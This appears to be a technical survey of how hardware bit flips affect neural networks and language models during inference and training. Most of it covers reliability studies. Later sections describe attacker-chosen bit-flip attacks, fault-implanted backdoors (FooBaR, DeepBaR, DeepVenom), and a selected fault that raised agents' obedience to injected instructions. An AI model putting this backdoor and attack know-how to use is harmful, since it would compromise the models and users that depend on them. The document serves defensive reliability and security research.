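| Sun and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Falcon and others, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | One or two bits in an activation, or two bits in a weight | Over 13 million injections |
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | Mainly Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma, 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters | One bit in an activation or a weight | Ten injections per test question in each setting, about 3,000 GPU-hours |
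| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters | One to eight bit flips in GPU instructions | 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model in most experiments |

In Sun and colleagues' campaign, task performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the fault-free score. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with two flipped bits in a weight, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average drop was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks that required generated text. A multiple-choice answer changes only if a wrong option scores higher than the right one, whereas a wrong word in generated text becomes input for every word after it.

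These averages combine many harmless faults with a few disastrous ones. Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to GSM8K into distorted text, such as endless repetition, and fluent text with a mistake. Weight faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for activation faults, and mantissa flips never caused distortion. Of the 120 possible pairs of bits in a 16-bit number, 15 include the top exponent bit, so a random pair includes it 12.5% of the time. This is close to the observed rate, so the model probably produced distorted text almost every time that bit flipped in a weight, and seldom otherwise.

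Sun and colleagues chose two-bit weight faults because error-correcting memory cannot correct them. Such memory usually detects them, however, so a real double flip would normally stop the program instead of producing a wrong answer. The results therefore show what happens when an error gets past that check or the memory has no check, but not how often either occurs.

### Timing and layer

*Not All Errors Are Equal* separates a response into three stages. The model first processes the prompt and fills the attention cache, then generates the first token, then generates the rest. The table gives accuracy averaged over the paper's three main models, for ARC and for a programming test called HumanEval:

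| Stage with the fault | ARC, activation fault | ARC, weight fault | HumanEval, activation fault | HumanEval, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.31% | 76.31% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prompt | 75.73% | 74.93% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 73.41% | 75.82% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| Later token | 76.22% | 76.31% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

On ARC, the first generated token is the answer, so an activation fault does the most harm while the model generates that token, and later faults have almost no effect. A weight fault does more damage while the model processes the prompt, because it then corrupts the cached vectors of many tokens. On HumanEval, a weight fault is worse than an activation fault at every stage because it keeps affecting new tokens, while an activation fault may have no further effect if it leaves the current token unchanged.

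Faults in later tokens caused little loss partly because the researchers allowed up to 512 tokens and chose the faulty step at random, so some faults landed after a short program was already complete. An average over steps can also hide a few critical ones. In one GSM8K problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps nearly all answers stayed correct, but at two steps up to 10% became wrong. The researchers suggest that these two steps produce tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in the calculation.

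A campaign that injects one fault per response also does not account for longer responses being exposed to faults for longer. Generating 1,000 tokens keeps the GPU busy roughly 100 times as long as generating ten, so a random transient fault is about 100 times as likely to occur during generation. A long response may therefore be at greater risk overall, even if each fault does less damage to it.

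The last three or four Transformer blocks were the most sensitive to activation faults at the first token, just as the last layer was the most sensitive in Beyer and colleagues' classifier. The difference between blocks was small. On ARC, Phi's accuracy was 81.26% to 82.21% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.16% to 80.39% with faults in the last three.

Within the last block, the down-projection was the most sensitive part. This matrix product shrinks a long intermediate vector back to the model's normal width. *Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes the sensitivity to the shrinking, which would concentrate errors in fewer numbers. That explanation is doubtful, because the injector changes the output after the multiplication has already shrunk the vector. A simpler explanation is that the output is added directly to the running total that all later layers use as input, without an activation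 function that could weaken the error first.

### Number formats, experts and model size

Sun and colleagues and *Not All Errors Are Equal* both find that FP16 tolerates bit flips best, followed by 32-bit floating-point numbers and then bfloat16, as bfloat16's wide range would suggest.

Quantized models, which store weights as small integers, did better than any of these. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly 100% of their performance under two-bit weight faults. An integer has no exponent, so a flip can change it only within a narrow range. But the scale factors that convert the integers back to ordinary weights are still floating-point, and many weights share each one, so a flip in a scale factor could rescale all of them at once.

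Results conflict on whether mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the sub-networks, or experts, for each token, tolerate faults better than ordinary models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that a weight fault during prompt processing lowered ARC accuracy by 0.66 points in a 41.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Phi and by 1.38 points in the ordinary version. Its explanation is that most experts are idle for any given token, so many faults have no effect. Sun and colleagues compared a different pair of models and found the mixture-of-experts model slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions, including ARC, but more resilient when generating text. They argue that a fault in one expert spreads through the prompt and causes later routers to choose different experts.

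Each group tested only one pair of models, and the two groups used different fault models and number formats, so neither result can be treated as a general rule. The router is clearly sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues injected faults only into routers during a translation task, 78.6% of the faults changed the choice of experts, and 47.4% of those changed at least one output token. But translation quality fell by only about 2%, and routers make up less than 0.1% of the model that *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested.

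These comparisons assume one fault per model, which favours large models. The mixture-of-experts version of Phi has 11 times as many weights as the ordinary version, so it would have 11 times as many weight faults if every stored bit were equally likely to flip. Even if each fault reduced its accuracy by half as much, it would still lose several times as much accuracy over a month of operation. Quantization would reduce the number of faults, because a 4-bit version of a model has a quarter as many weight bits as a 16-bit version.

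The evidence on size alone is also mixed. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* lists model scale, architecture and task difficulty among the main influences. The second study used smaller models, injected faults into instructions, which can also crash the program, and counted any changed token as silent corruption. Both results may be correct, since the two studies measured different things.

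### Reasoning and agents

Sun and colleagues compared models solving GSM8K problems step by step with the same models giving only the final number. Although written reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong, the models lost less performance under every fault type when they reasoned step by step. With activation faults, they lost almost none, since they could sometimes correct an earlier mistake.

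The comparison favours reasoning, however, because the activation faults hit the reasoning tokens but not the final answer. It is also consistent with the finding that GSM8K was the most vulnerable task overall, because a mathematics problem has one exact answer. An uncorrected error loses the whole mark, while a wrong word in a translation loses only part of it.

Agents have another way to recover, because they see the results of their actions. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 27 to 30 billion parameters on 218 tasks that included controlling smart-home devices and using office software. They made more than 2,400 fault-free runs and 4,300 runs with two flipped bits in a random weight. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they kept the fault in place through every step of a task.

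When one of the two Qwen models produced a malformed tool call, such as a command with a missing argument, the agents still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs. In those runs, they noticed that nothing had changed, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and tried again. With the third model, Granite, they recovered in only 3.3% of such runs. No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. Token storms occurred in 11.3% of the office runs with one Qwen model but 1.3% with its successor, so even closely related models can react differently.

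Faults also made the agents generate more tokens. On the smart-home tasks, average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Across all three benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. A limit on repeated tokens would therefore prevent most of the increase, though it wouldn't catch fluent mistakes such as a wrong payment amount.

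### Faults chosen by an attacker

Most random flips land in unimportant bits, and the effects of the rest partly cancel out. If 100 flips each shift an output score by the same amount s in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 10 times s. An attacker who knows the direction of each effect can choose 100 flips that all shift the score the same way, for a total of 100 times s, and can also choose the weights whose flips shift the score most.

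*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. In an image classifier with 8-bit weights, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker needs even fewer flips when the weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) found that flipping the right bit in any one of 40% to 50% of a model's parameters could lower accuracy by more than 10%.

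An attack can make a model misclassify inputs that contain a particular pattern while barely affecting its accuracy on others. OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, flips one bit of one weight in an image classifier's last layer. The classifier then gives the attacker's chosen label to images that contain the pattern. This succeeded for 99.6% of such images on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. OneFlip works on a finished model, whereas some other attacks implant backdoors through faults during training.

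In 2026, Rubey and colleagues tested whether random weight faults changed how often language-model agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they were reading. The average barely changed; for one Qwen model, it was 32.5% with faults and 32.7% without. They then took one fault that had led to a successful attack and applied it throughout the benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks based on the messaging program Slack, while the agent remained as good at its ordinary work. Because they selected a fault that had already caused a failure, the result doesn't show how common such faults are, but it does show that an average over random faults can conceal a dangerous one.

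*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that attackers can flip bits in GPU memory, which had long been unclear. It used Rowhammer, a well-known weakness of ordinary computer memory that lets a program disturb memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly accessing their neighbours. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, the attack produced eight bit flips, and a single flip was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The attack produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

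NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which the A6000 supports but does not use by default. Error correction fixes isolated bit flips like the ones the researchers found. They measured that it slows machine learning inference by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. Some newer GPUs have error correction built into the memory chips.

Even without error correction, an attacker faces several obstacles. The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the victim's model, which is possible when customers share hardware but not when one company controls the whole machine. Few memory cells can flip, and a given cell often flips in only one direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A useful weight bit must be stored in such a cell and have the right starting value, and the attacker seldom controls where the system places the model in memory. Choosing the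 best bit also requires knowing the weights, which are public for an open model but secret if a company doesn't release them.

These limits constrain an attack like OneFlip, which needs one of a small number of specific bits, more than an attack meant only to ruin a floating-point model. The latter can use any of millions of exponent bits, so it requires little control over which bit flips and little knowledge of the weights. Random-fault campaigns don't estimate the risk of either attack, because that risk depends on the attacker's access and skill, not the hardware's failure rate.

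### Training networks to tolerate faults

Developers can also use fault injection to make a model more robust. In fault-aware training, they corrupt activations on purpose while the network is learning, so that it settles on weights that still work when a similar fault occurs during inference. Ordinary training minimizes the loss L(w) over the weights w. Fault-aware training minimizes the average

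E_f[L(w, f)]

where f is a fault, or no fault, drawn at random from the fault model. The method adds no computation during inference.

Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, applied it to small image classifiers whose weights and activations have one or a few bits. They wanted to protect against a permanent hardware fault that leaves a channel, one of the feature maps a layer produces, stuck at a fixed value. During training, an extra layer replaced random channels with stuck values and blocked the gradient through them. They then tested the trained network with each channel stuck in turn and recorded the worst result.

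| Network and test | Ordinary training, no fault | Ordinary training, worst channel fault | Fault-aware training, no fault | Fault-aware training, worst channel fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit network, CIFAR-10 | 84.57% | 50.83% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| DoReFa-Net, ImageNet | 54.16% | 22.80% | 54.19% | 49.92% |

The 50.83% in the first row also shows that the benefits of quantization described earlier are limited. Small integers keep a single flipped bit from creating an enormous number, but they do not protect a network that loses an entire channel.

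Fault-aware training also reduced the need for spare hardware. A common safeguard is to compute critical channels three times and take a majority vote. Keeping the worst-case error at 13.84% in one network would have required triplicating 278 channels after ordinary training, but only two after fault-aware training.

Part of the gain came from regularization, because random disturbances discouraged the network from relying too heavily on any one channel. Zahid and colleagues compared fault-aware training with a standard technique that sets random channels to zero during training. The standard technique had better worst-case accuracy against stuck channels in four of five networks. But fault-aware training did better in all three networks tested against a fault that held the same pixel fixed in every channel, for example by 86.55% to 82.48%.

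Cavagnero and colleagues tried to protect a larger classifier, ResNet-44, against the multi-element errors that radiation causes. They injected errors into 75% of the training images, for a total of about 3.75 million injections, and increased the maximum size of the errors as training went on. Training time rose from about 50 to 70 minutes. They also replaced the activation function with one that caps its output at 6, and moved it ahead of normalization to cut off extreme values first. On CIFAR-10, the share of faults that caused a misclassification dropped from over 37.5% to 3.7%.

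Fault-aware training did not achieve this alone. With the usual order of layers, the capped activation function recovered about eight percentage points of lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding injected faults to training brought little more. The full gain of about 12 points required reordering the layers. According to the paper, the injected errors had distorted the averages that the normalization layers learn during training. Faults still changed the hardened network's output about as often as before, but they changed its chosen label much less often.

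Both studies used small image classifiers, so their gains may not carry over to language models. Modern language models usually have activation functions without an upper limit, and adding one would mean changing and retraining the model. A 40% increase in training time is minor for a 50-minute run but would be very expensive for a large language model.

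## Injecting faults in the forward pass of training

A wrong activation during inference affects only the response in progress, but during training it can also change the weights and so affect every later step. The harm depends on how the error reaches the weight gradients and on whether later fault-free steps correct the change to the weights.

### Two routes from an activation to the weights

As the earlier example of saved activations showed, a forward fault can reach a linear layer's weight gradient gxᵀ both through the loss and through the saved input x. If the fault adds an error δ to x, and so changes the output gradient g by ε, the weight gradient becomes

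(g + ε)(x + δ)ᵀ = gxᵀ + εxᵀ + gδᵀ + εδᵀ

The term gxᵀ is the correct gradient, εxᵀ is the error through the loss, gδᵀ is the error from the saved activation, and εδᵀ is the product of the two errors. In the earlier example, the entry that rose from 2 to 992 is the sum of 2, 60, 30 and 900, so most of the increase came from the product.

That example used a squared-error loss and no normalization. In a language model, cross-entropy loss limits the gradient at the output, and normalization also limits it inside the network. If a normalization layer divides a token's vector by 1,000 in the forward pass, it also divides the gradient flowing back to that token by about 1,000. The weight gradient is also an average over many tokens, so an error confined to one token has less effect on it.

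An error that propagates through the loss can affect the weight gradients of every layer. An error in a saved activation directly affects only the layer that reads it, although later layers also save wrong inputs.

### Why later steps undo some errors and not others

Once the step is over, only a change in the weights and some traces in the optimizer state remain. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance e in some direction adds roughly ½he² to the loss, where h is the curvature in that direction. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies e by (1 − ηh) at every clean step. With η = 0.1 and an initial displacement of 1, two directions compare as follows:

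| Direction | Curvature h | Extra loss right after the fault | Extra loss after 50 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Flat | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Training soon corrects a displacement in the steep direction, even though it is obvious at first, but a displacement in the flat direction is hard to see and almost permanent. This is only a rough guide, because real training involves millions of directions and an optimizer that adjusts its step sizes, but it shows why the size of a loss spike poorly predicts lasting damage.

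### Which activations cause lasting damage

Xia and colleagues corrupted the output of one component at a time in a single Transformer block, using layer 20 of SmolLM2-135M and layer 5 of NanoChat-GPT-124M. In 1% of training steps (about eight of 814 for SmolLM2 and ten of 953 for NanoChat), they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 random elements. They compared the largest and the final loss deviation with the differences between clean runs.

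Besides the keys and values introduced earlier, attention uses a query, the current token's vector that the model compares with each key. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The two models gave the same broad pattern:

| Corrupted output | Immediate change in loss | Deviation at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Modest | Largest |
| Normalization layers | Among the largest | Among the largest |
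| Values, MLP and whole block | Among the largest | Mostly fades |

The immediate change in loss includes the loss at the faulty step, which reflects wrong activations more than wrong weights. The effect of the wrong activations disappears at the next clean step, which helps explain why a fault in the values or the MLP can cause a large spike but have little lasting effect.

The paper's summary emphasizes queries and keys, but the normalization results deserve as much attention. The first normalization layer in a block feeds the queries, keys and values, so faults there unsurprisingly combine both kinds of damage. The second feeds only the MLP, so the lasting effect of faults there can't come from disturbed attention in the same block. A likelier explanation is that a fault in a normalization layer's output comes too late for that layer to shrink it, and the program saves the wrong values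 for computing the weight gradients of the next matrices.

NanoChat also normalizes its queries and keys, which absorbs errors from the matrix products that compute them. Faults injected after this extra normalization still caused the largest final deviations.

### How softmax hides a corrupted key

A small example shows how a key can be badly wrong while the loss barely moves. A token has the query (1, 0.5, 0) and can attend to three tokens:

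| Token | Key | Score (query · key) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| C | (−2, 4, 2) | 0 | 2.5 |

Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights aⱼ, and the output is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, as before. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) If the gradient of the loss with respect to o is 1, the gradient with respect to the query is

Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ − o)kⱼ

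where kⱼ is the key of token j. Each fault below flips one exponent bit in a number belonging to token C, multiplying it by 256:

| Fault | Attention to A, B and C | Output | Gradient for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2.29 | (−0.25, 0.08, 0.04) |
| Key entry −2 → −512 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0% | 2.27 | (−0.20, 0, 0) |
| Key entry 4 → 1,024 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.50 | (0, 0, 0) |
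| Key entry 2 → 512 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2.29 | (−0.25, 0.08, 9.69) |
| Value 2.5 → 640 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 59.68 | (−195, 209, 104) |

When −2 becomes −512, the key changes by 104 times its own length, but the output changes by only 0.9%. Softmax gives token C almost no weight, and the other two values happen to average to nearly the same number. When 4 becomes 1,024, token C gets all the attention, but the output rises only to 2.50 because it is still an average of correct values. A fault in a value has no such limit and makes the output 26 times too large.

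Xia and colleagues found the same contrast when they traced faults through the two models. Softmax and the residual connections strongly reduced errors in queries and keys, but errors in values and the MLP still showed up as abnormally large numbers.

They attribute the lasting damage to the altered attention, which they say continues to influence later weight updates. But the altered attention exists for only one step, so any later influence has to pass through the weights or the optimizer. The example suggests two ways this could happen. If one token receives all the attention, the query's gradient is zero, and the model learns nothing from that step about which tokens the query should attend to. If the corrupted key entry meets a zero in the query, the output and the loss stay the same, but the saved key makes one entry of the gradient 256 times too large. The experiments don't show which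 effect matters more.

The value fault also appears to do the most damage to the gradient, because the example holds the incoming gradient at 1. In a real model, the next normalization layer would shrink that gradient along with the oversized output, and gradient clipping would limit what remained of the gradient.

In another test, Xia and colleagues monitored the size of the running total between layers in Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The monitor missed 32 faults in the attention scores at each of three fault sizes: 10, 1,000 and 100,000 elements. This would be expected if softmax hides such faults, but the monitor also missed 45 faults in the attention weights at each size. Those weights come after softmax, so nothing should have kept the errors small. Perhaps the software computed attention in a fused kernel that never read the corrupted tensor.

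### How far the ranking holds

Xia and colleagues repeated the forward experiments on SmolLM2 with one setting changed at a time:

- **Rate:** faults in 0.1% of steps instead of 1%.
- **Layer:** layer 10 instead of layer 20.
- **Amount:** 1% of each tensor instead of 100,000 elements, since a fixed number corrupts a larger share of a small tensor.

In all three variants, faults in queries and keys left a final deviation larger than any difference between clean runs. Normalization outputs remained vulnerable, and faults in values, the MLP and the block output again caused mainly temporary spikes. At the lower rate of 0.1%, only about one of the 814 steps was faulty, so a single faulty step was apparently enough to leave a measurable change.

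All these runs used heavy corruption and the same random seeds, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on which elements, bits and steps the injector selected. Tests with only ten corrupted elements per injection suggest that small forward faults matter far less. Those tests mixed forward and backward faults, and when Xia and colleagues protected only the backward pass, the final loss deviation fell by 98% in Llama and 95% in Qwen. The forward faults remained, so they can have caused little of the original deviation.

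### Faults inside the forward matrix products

Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted much less data at a time in their kernel-by-kernel tests of the 60-million-parameter model. Without faults, its evaluation loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 ± 0.006 across ten random seeds. Nearly all the measurable increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass.

Forward faults did have other effects:

- **Brief loss spikes.** In two of the five forward kernels, flips in two of the lower exponent bits sometimes caused a small spike in training loss, which returned to its previous level at once. Altenbernd and colleagues note that ordinary training can produce similar spikes.
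- **Extreme attention scores.** In one kernel, flips in four exponent bits raised the largest attention score to between 3 × 10³ and 3 × 10²⁰. These flips multiply an affected number of 2 or more by factors from 256 to about 2 × 10¹⁹, so both ends of the range fit an ordinary contribution of roughly 10 to 20.
- **NaN.** Flips in the top exponent bit produced NaN in almost every kernel, forward or backward. If NaN reaches the weights, no later clean step can repair them.
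- **Different weights.** Every faulty run ended with weights that differed from those of the fault-free run, even when the evaluation loss was normal.

The extreme scores are more useful than the loss spikes for detecting faults. Attention scores normally change smoothly from step to step, and even an unusually large weight update would not make them jump by many orders of magnitude. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore regard such a jump as strong evidence of corruption.

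Xia and colleagues found that query and key faults caused the most persistent forward damage, while Altenbernd and colleagues produced absurd attention scores with little effect on evaluation loss. The difference in measurement can explain much of this apparent disagreement. Xia and colleagues' threshold for a lasting change in SmolLM2, 0.000456, is about a thirteenth of the ±0.006 variation in Altenbernd and colleagues' baseline, so a fault could leave a deviation ten times the threshold and still fall within that variation. Xia and colleagues also injected much heavier corruption, which made lasting effects more likely.

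The results suggest that a small forward fault that does not produce NaN usually has little effect on the loss. But both studies used small models and short runs, so it is unclear whether slight deviations would grow or fade over a full training run.

### Backdoors implanted by faults during training

The faults so far were random with respect to the training data. An attacker who can choose when faults occur could use them to plant a backdoor in the network. Suppose the attacker corrupts a layer's output only when the network is training on pictures of owls. The labels are correct, so the later layers learn to associate the corrupted pattern with "owl". Clean pictures rarely produce that pattern, so continued training may do little to remove the association. After deployment, the attacker can use the backdoor without further faults by supplying an input that produces a similar pattern inside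 the network. A random hardware defect is unlikely to create such a backdoor because its errors don't depend on the label.

Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of attack in *FooBaR* and tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They forced some of a layer's outputs to zero for half of the training images in the chosen class. Across 100 backdoored versions of one network, accuracy on ordinary digits was between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without an attack. A normal accuracy test would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

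In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (HOST hardware-security conference, 2022), Cai, Zhang and Yao considered bit flips in stored activations. Their backdoors worked on 99.98% of attempts on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.6 percentage points. As a control, they searched for a trigger pattern in a network trained without faults, and the pattern worked less than 25% of the time, so the faults accounted for most of the backdoors' success.

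*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the first approach to larger image classifiers during fine-tuning. The success rate depended heavily on the depth of the corrupted layer. For VGG-19, it was 6.9% for an early layer, 46.0% for a middle layer and 98.3% for a deep one. These figures do not measure how often the same altered images would have fooled an unattacked network. Confidence in the attacker's label also varied. DenseNet-121 assigned that label to 88.9% of the images, but never with a confidence above 10%.

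Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, in *DeepVenom*, moved the target from activations to weights. Weights stay in memory throughout training, whereas activations soon disappear, which makes weights a more practical target for an attack on memory. The studies also differ in the access they assume and in how much they demonstrated on hardware:

| Study | Access the attacker needs | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
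| Breier and colleagues | A view of the training inputs, precisely timed faults, and some of the finished model's weights | Simulated in software |
| Cai and colleagues | A program on the training machine, faults timed to one class, partial knowledge of the model's design, and queries to the finished model | Simulated faults, with limits based on measurements of real memory modules |
| Martínez-Mejía and colleagues | Precisely timed faults, and the finished model's weights and code | Simulated in software |
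| *DeepVenom* | A program on the training machine, the public model that the victim starts from, and a small part of the training data | Real bit flips on machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory |

The three activation attacks show that networks can learn from well-timed faults, but they don't show that an attacker could produce those faults in a real training system. *DeepVenom* offers much stronger evidence of feasibility, with an average success rate of 97.8% after 11 to 49 bit flips. But it attacked image models being fine-tuned on ordinary processors, with weights in main memory, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on a large language model training across many GPUs.

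*DeepVenom* also shows that clean training can partly undo such an attack. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoor after the first set of bit flips, so the attack needed further flips to stabilise it. When the victim used a different optimizer and learning rate than the attacker had planned for, the success rate on one model fell from 95.8% to 58.0%.

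## Injecting faults in the gradient computation

Softmax, normalization and the loss can limit a forward error before it reaches the weights. The backward pass offers less protection because every operation in it is linear in the incoming gradient, so scaling up the error going into a layer scales up the error coming out by the same factor. Normalization, for example, shrinks an enormous entry in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it divides by a size saved during the forward pass, which a corrupted gradient cannot change. A fault can still disappear where a derivative is zero, but otherwise the first step that limits an oversized gradient is clipping, which happens after every layer has finished.

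### How far a gradient fault spreads

A fault in a layer's weight gradient affects only that layer's update, because no other layer uses that gradient. The gradients of all earlier layers are computed from the layer's input gradient, so a fault there can spread to all of them.

To see the difference, put a layer V in front of the layer W from the first section, so that x = Vu. Let V have the rows (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and let u = (1, 3), which gives x = (2, 1) as before. The input gradient of W, (−5, 4), is also the output gradient of V. V's weight gradient is therefore (−5, 4)ᵀ times the row (1, 3), and V passes Vᵀ(−5, 4)ᵀ further back. Each fault below multiplies one number by 16:

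| Fault | Weight gradient of W | Weight gradient of V | Gradient passed further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) and (−4, −2) | (−5, −15) and (4, 12) | (−3, −1) |
| Weight gradient of W, 2 → 32 | (32, 1) and (−4, −2) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Input gradient of W, −5 → −80 | Unchanged | (−80, −240) and (4, 12) | (72, −76) |

The weight-gradient fault corrupts one number. The input-gradient fault corrupts a whole row of V's weight gradient and then both numbers that V passes back, so every entry in the weight gradient of the layer before V will usually be wrong.

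The damage therefore depends on how deep in the network the fault occurs. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, each of the 12 blocks has about 7.1 million weights in its matrices. A fault in the gradient that the last block passes back can disturb the updates of about 78 million weights in the 11 blocks before it. The same fault in the first block's input gradient can reach only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

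### Why small gradients are fragile

The size of an error depends on the bit that flips and on whether that bit was 0 or 1. Let e₀ to e₇ be the eight exponent bits of a bfloat16 number, with e₇ the top one. The exponent field is E = Σⱼ eⱼ2ʲ, and the number's magnitude is proportional to 2^(E − 127). Flipping eⱼ from 0 to 1 adds 2ʲ to E, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts 2ʲ. The magnitude therefore changes by a factor of

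- 2^(2^j) if eⱼ was 0
- 2^(−2^j) if eⱼ was 1

Xia and colleagues base their analysis of gradient faults on this formula. It applies when the old and new numbers are both ordinary values, since the format reserves exponent code 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and code 255 for infinity and NaN.

Faults that enlarge a gradient entry are more harmful than faults that shrink it. Shrinking an entry changes it by less than its own size, which is like losing that entry for one step, but enlarging it can change it by billions of times its size.

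Xia and colleagues protect gradients by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, has the exponent code 127 − 20 = 107, which is 01101011 in binary. Scaling raises the gradient to 2⁻⁵, with code 122, or 01111010. The table shows the effect of flipping each exponent bit in turn, first without scaling and then with it. The last column shows the scaled gradient after the flip and the division by 2¹⁵.

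| Flipped bit | Unscaled gradient 2⁻²⁰ becomes | Scaled gradient 2⁻⁵ becomes | Scaled result after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ | 2⁻²¹ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻¹⁹ |
| e₁ | 2⁻²² | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻²² |
| e₂ | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻¹⁶ |
| e₃ | 2⁻²⁸ | 2⁻¹³ | 2⁻²⁸ |
| e₄ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻²¹ | 2⁻³⁶ |
| e₅ | 2⁻⁵² | 2⁻³⁷ | 2⁻⁵² |
| e₆ | 2⁻⁸⁴ | 2⁻⁶⁹ | 2⁻⁸⁴ |
| e₇ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹²³ | 2¹⁰⁸ |

Scaling changes the final result of a flip for only two of the eight bits. The important one is e₄, where a flip turns a gradient of a millionth into a sixteenth without scaling but makes it negligible with scaling. Flipping e₀ doubles the scaled gradient instead of halving it, but this change hardly matters.

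Flipping the top bit still amplifies the gradient. The bit is 0 in both codes, and flipping it produces a final value of 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³², with or without scaling. Scaling also increases the risk of overflow, which occurs at about 2¹²⁸ in bfloat16. The scaled error could grow only by another factor of 32 before overflowing, compared with a factor of a million for the unscaled error. The top bit would be 1 only if the scaled gradient were at least 2, which requires a scaling factor of 2²¹ for this gradient. Its exponent code would then be 10000000, so flipping any of the other seven bits would amplify it.

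Apart from the top bit, the worst possible amplification depends on the size of the gradient:

| Magnitude of the gradient | Highest bit below e₇ that can be 0 | Largest amplification from that bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁵ to 1 | e₃ | 256 |
| 2⁻³¹ to 2⁻¹⁵ | e₄ | 65,536 |
| 2⁻⁶³ to 2⁻³¹ | e₅ | 4.3 billion |

Small gradients are fragile in this sense, but flips below the top exponent bit can amplify them only up to a limit. A number smaller than 2 has an exponent code of at most 127, and no flip below the top bit can raise the code above 127, so the number stays smaller than 2. Only a flip of the top bit can turn a small gradient directly into an extremely large one.

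Xia and colleagues tested whether amplification predicts damage. For nine scaling factors, they estimated the risk by multiplying the probability that each bit is 0 by the square of the relative change its flip would cause. The rank correlation between these estimates and the measured final loss deviations was 0.87 for Qwen3-0.6B (p = 0.005) and 0.65 for Llama 3.2-1B (p = 0.067), so the evidence is weaker for Llama.

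They also sampled about 6.3 million gradient values at each of 154 public checkpoints spanning the training of Pythia-1B, a language model. The best scaling factor changed often during warm-up, when the learning rate rises. After step 4,000, 2¹⁵ stayed close to the best choice for 74,000 steps, and 2¹³ for the rest of the run. This suggests that the distribution of gradient sizes changes slowly after warm-up, so an experimenter can measure it once and use the result for a long stretch of training to estimate which bits are dangerous.

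### Faults inside the backward matrix products

The experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues show what happens when the flip occurs inside the arithmetic. Their test of all bit positions, described in the first section, covered forward and backward kernels together. The amplification factors help explain its results:

| Bit of the bfloat16 input | Factor if the bit was 0 | Outcome after 1,000 steps |
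|---|---|---|
| Mantissa bits | Less than 2 | No noticeable effect |
| e₀, e₁, e₂ | 2, 4, 16 | No noticeable effect |
| e₃, e₄ | 256 and 65,536 | Higher evaluation loss |
| e₅, e₆, e₇ | 4.3 × 10⁹, 1.8 × 10¹⁹, 3.4 × 10³⁸ | NaN |
| Sign bit | −1 | No noticeable effect |

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, so making one term 16 times too large often changes the sum only modestly, but a term 256 times too large can dominate it.

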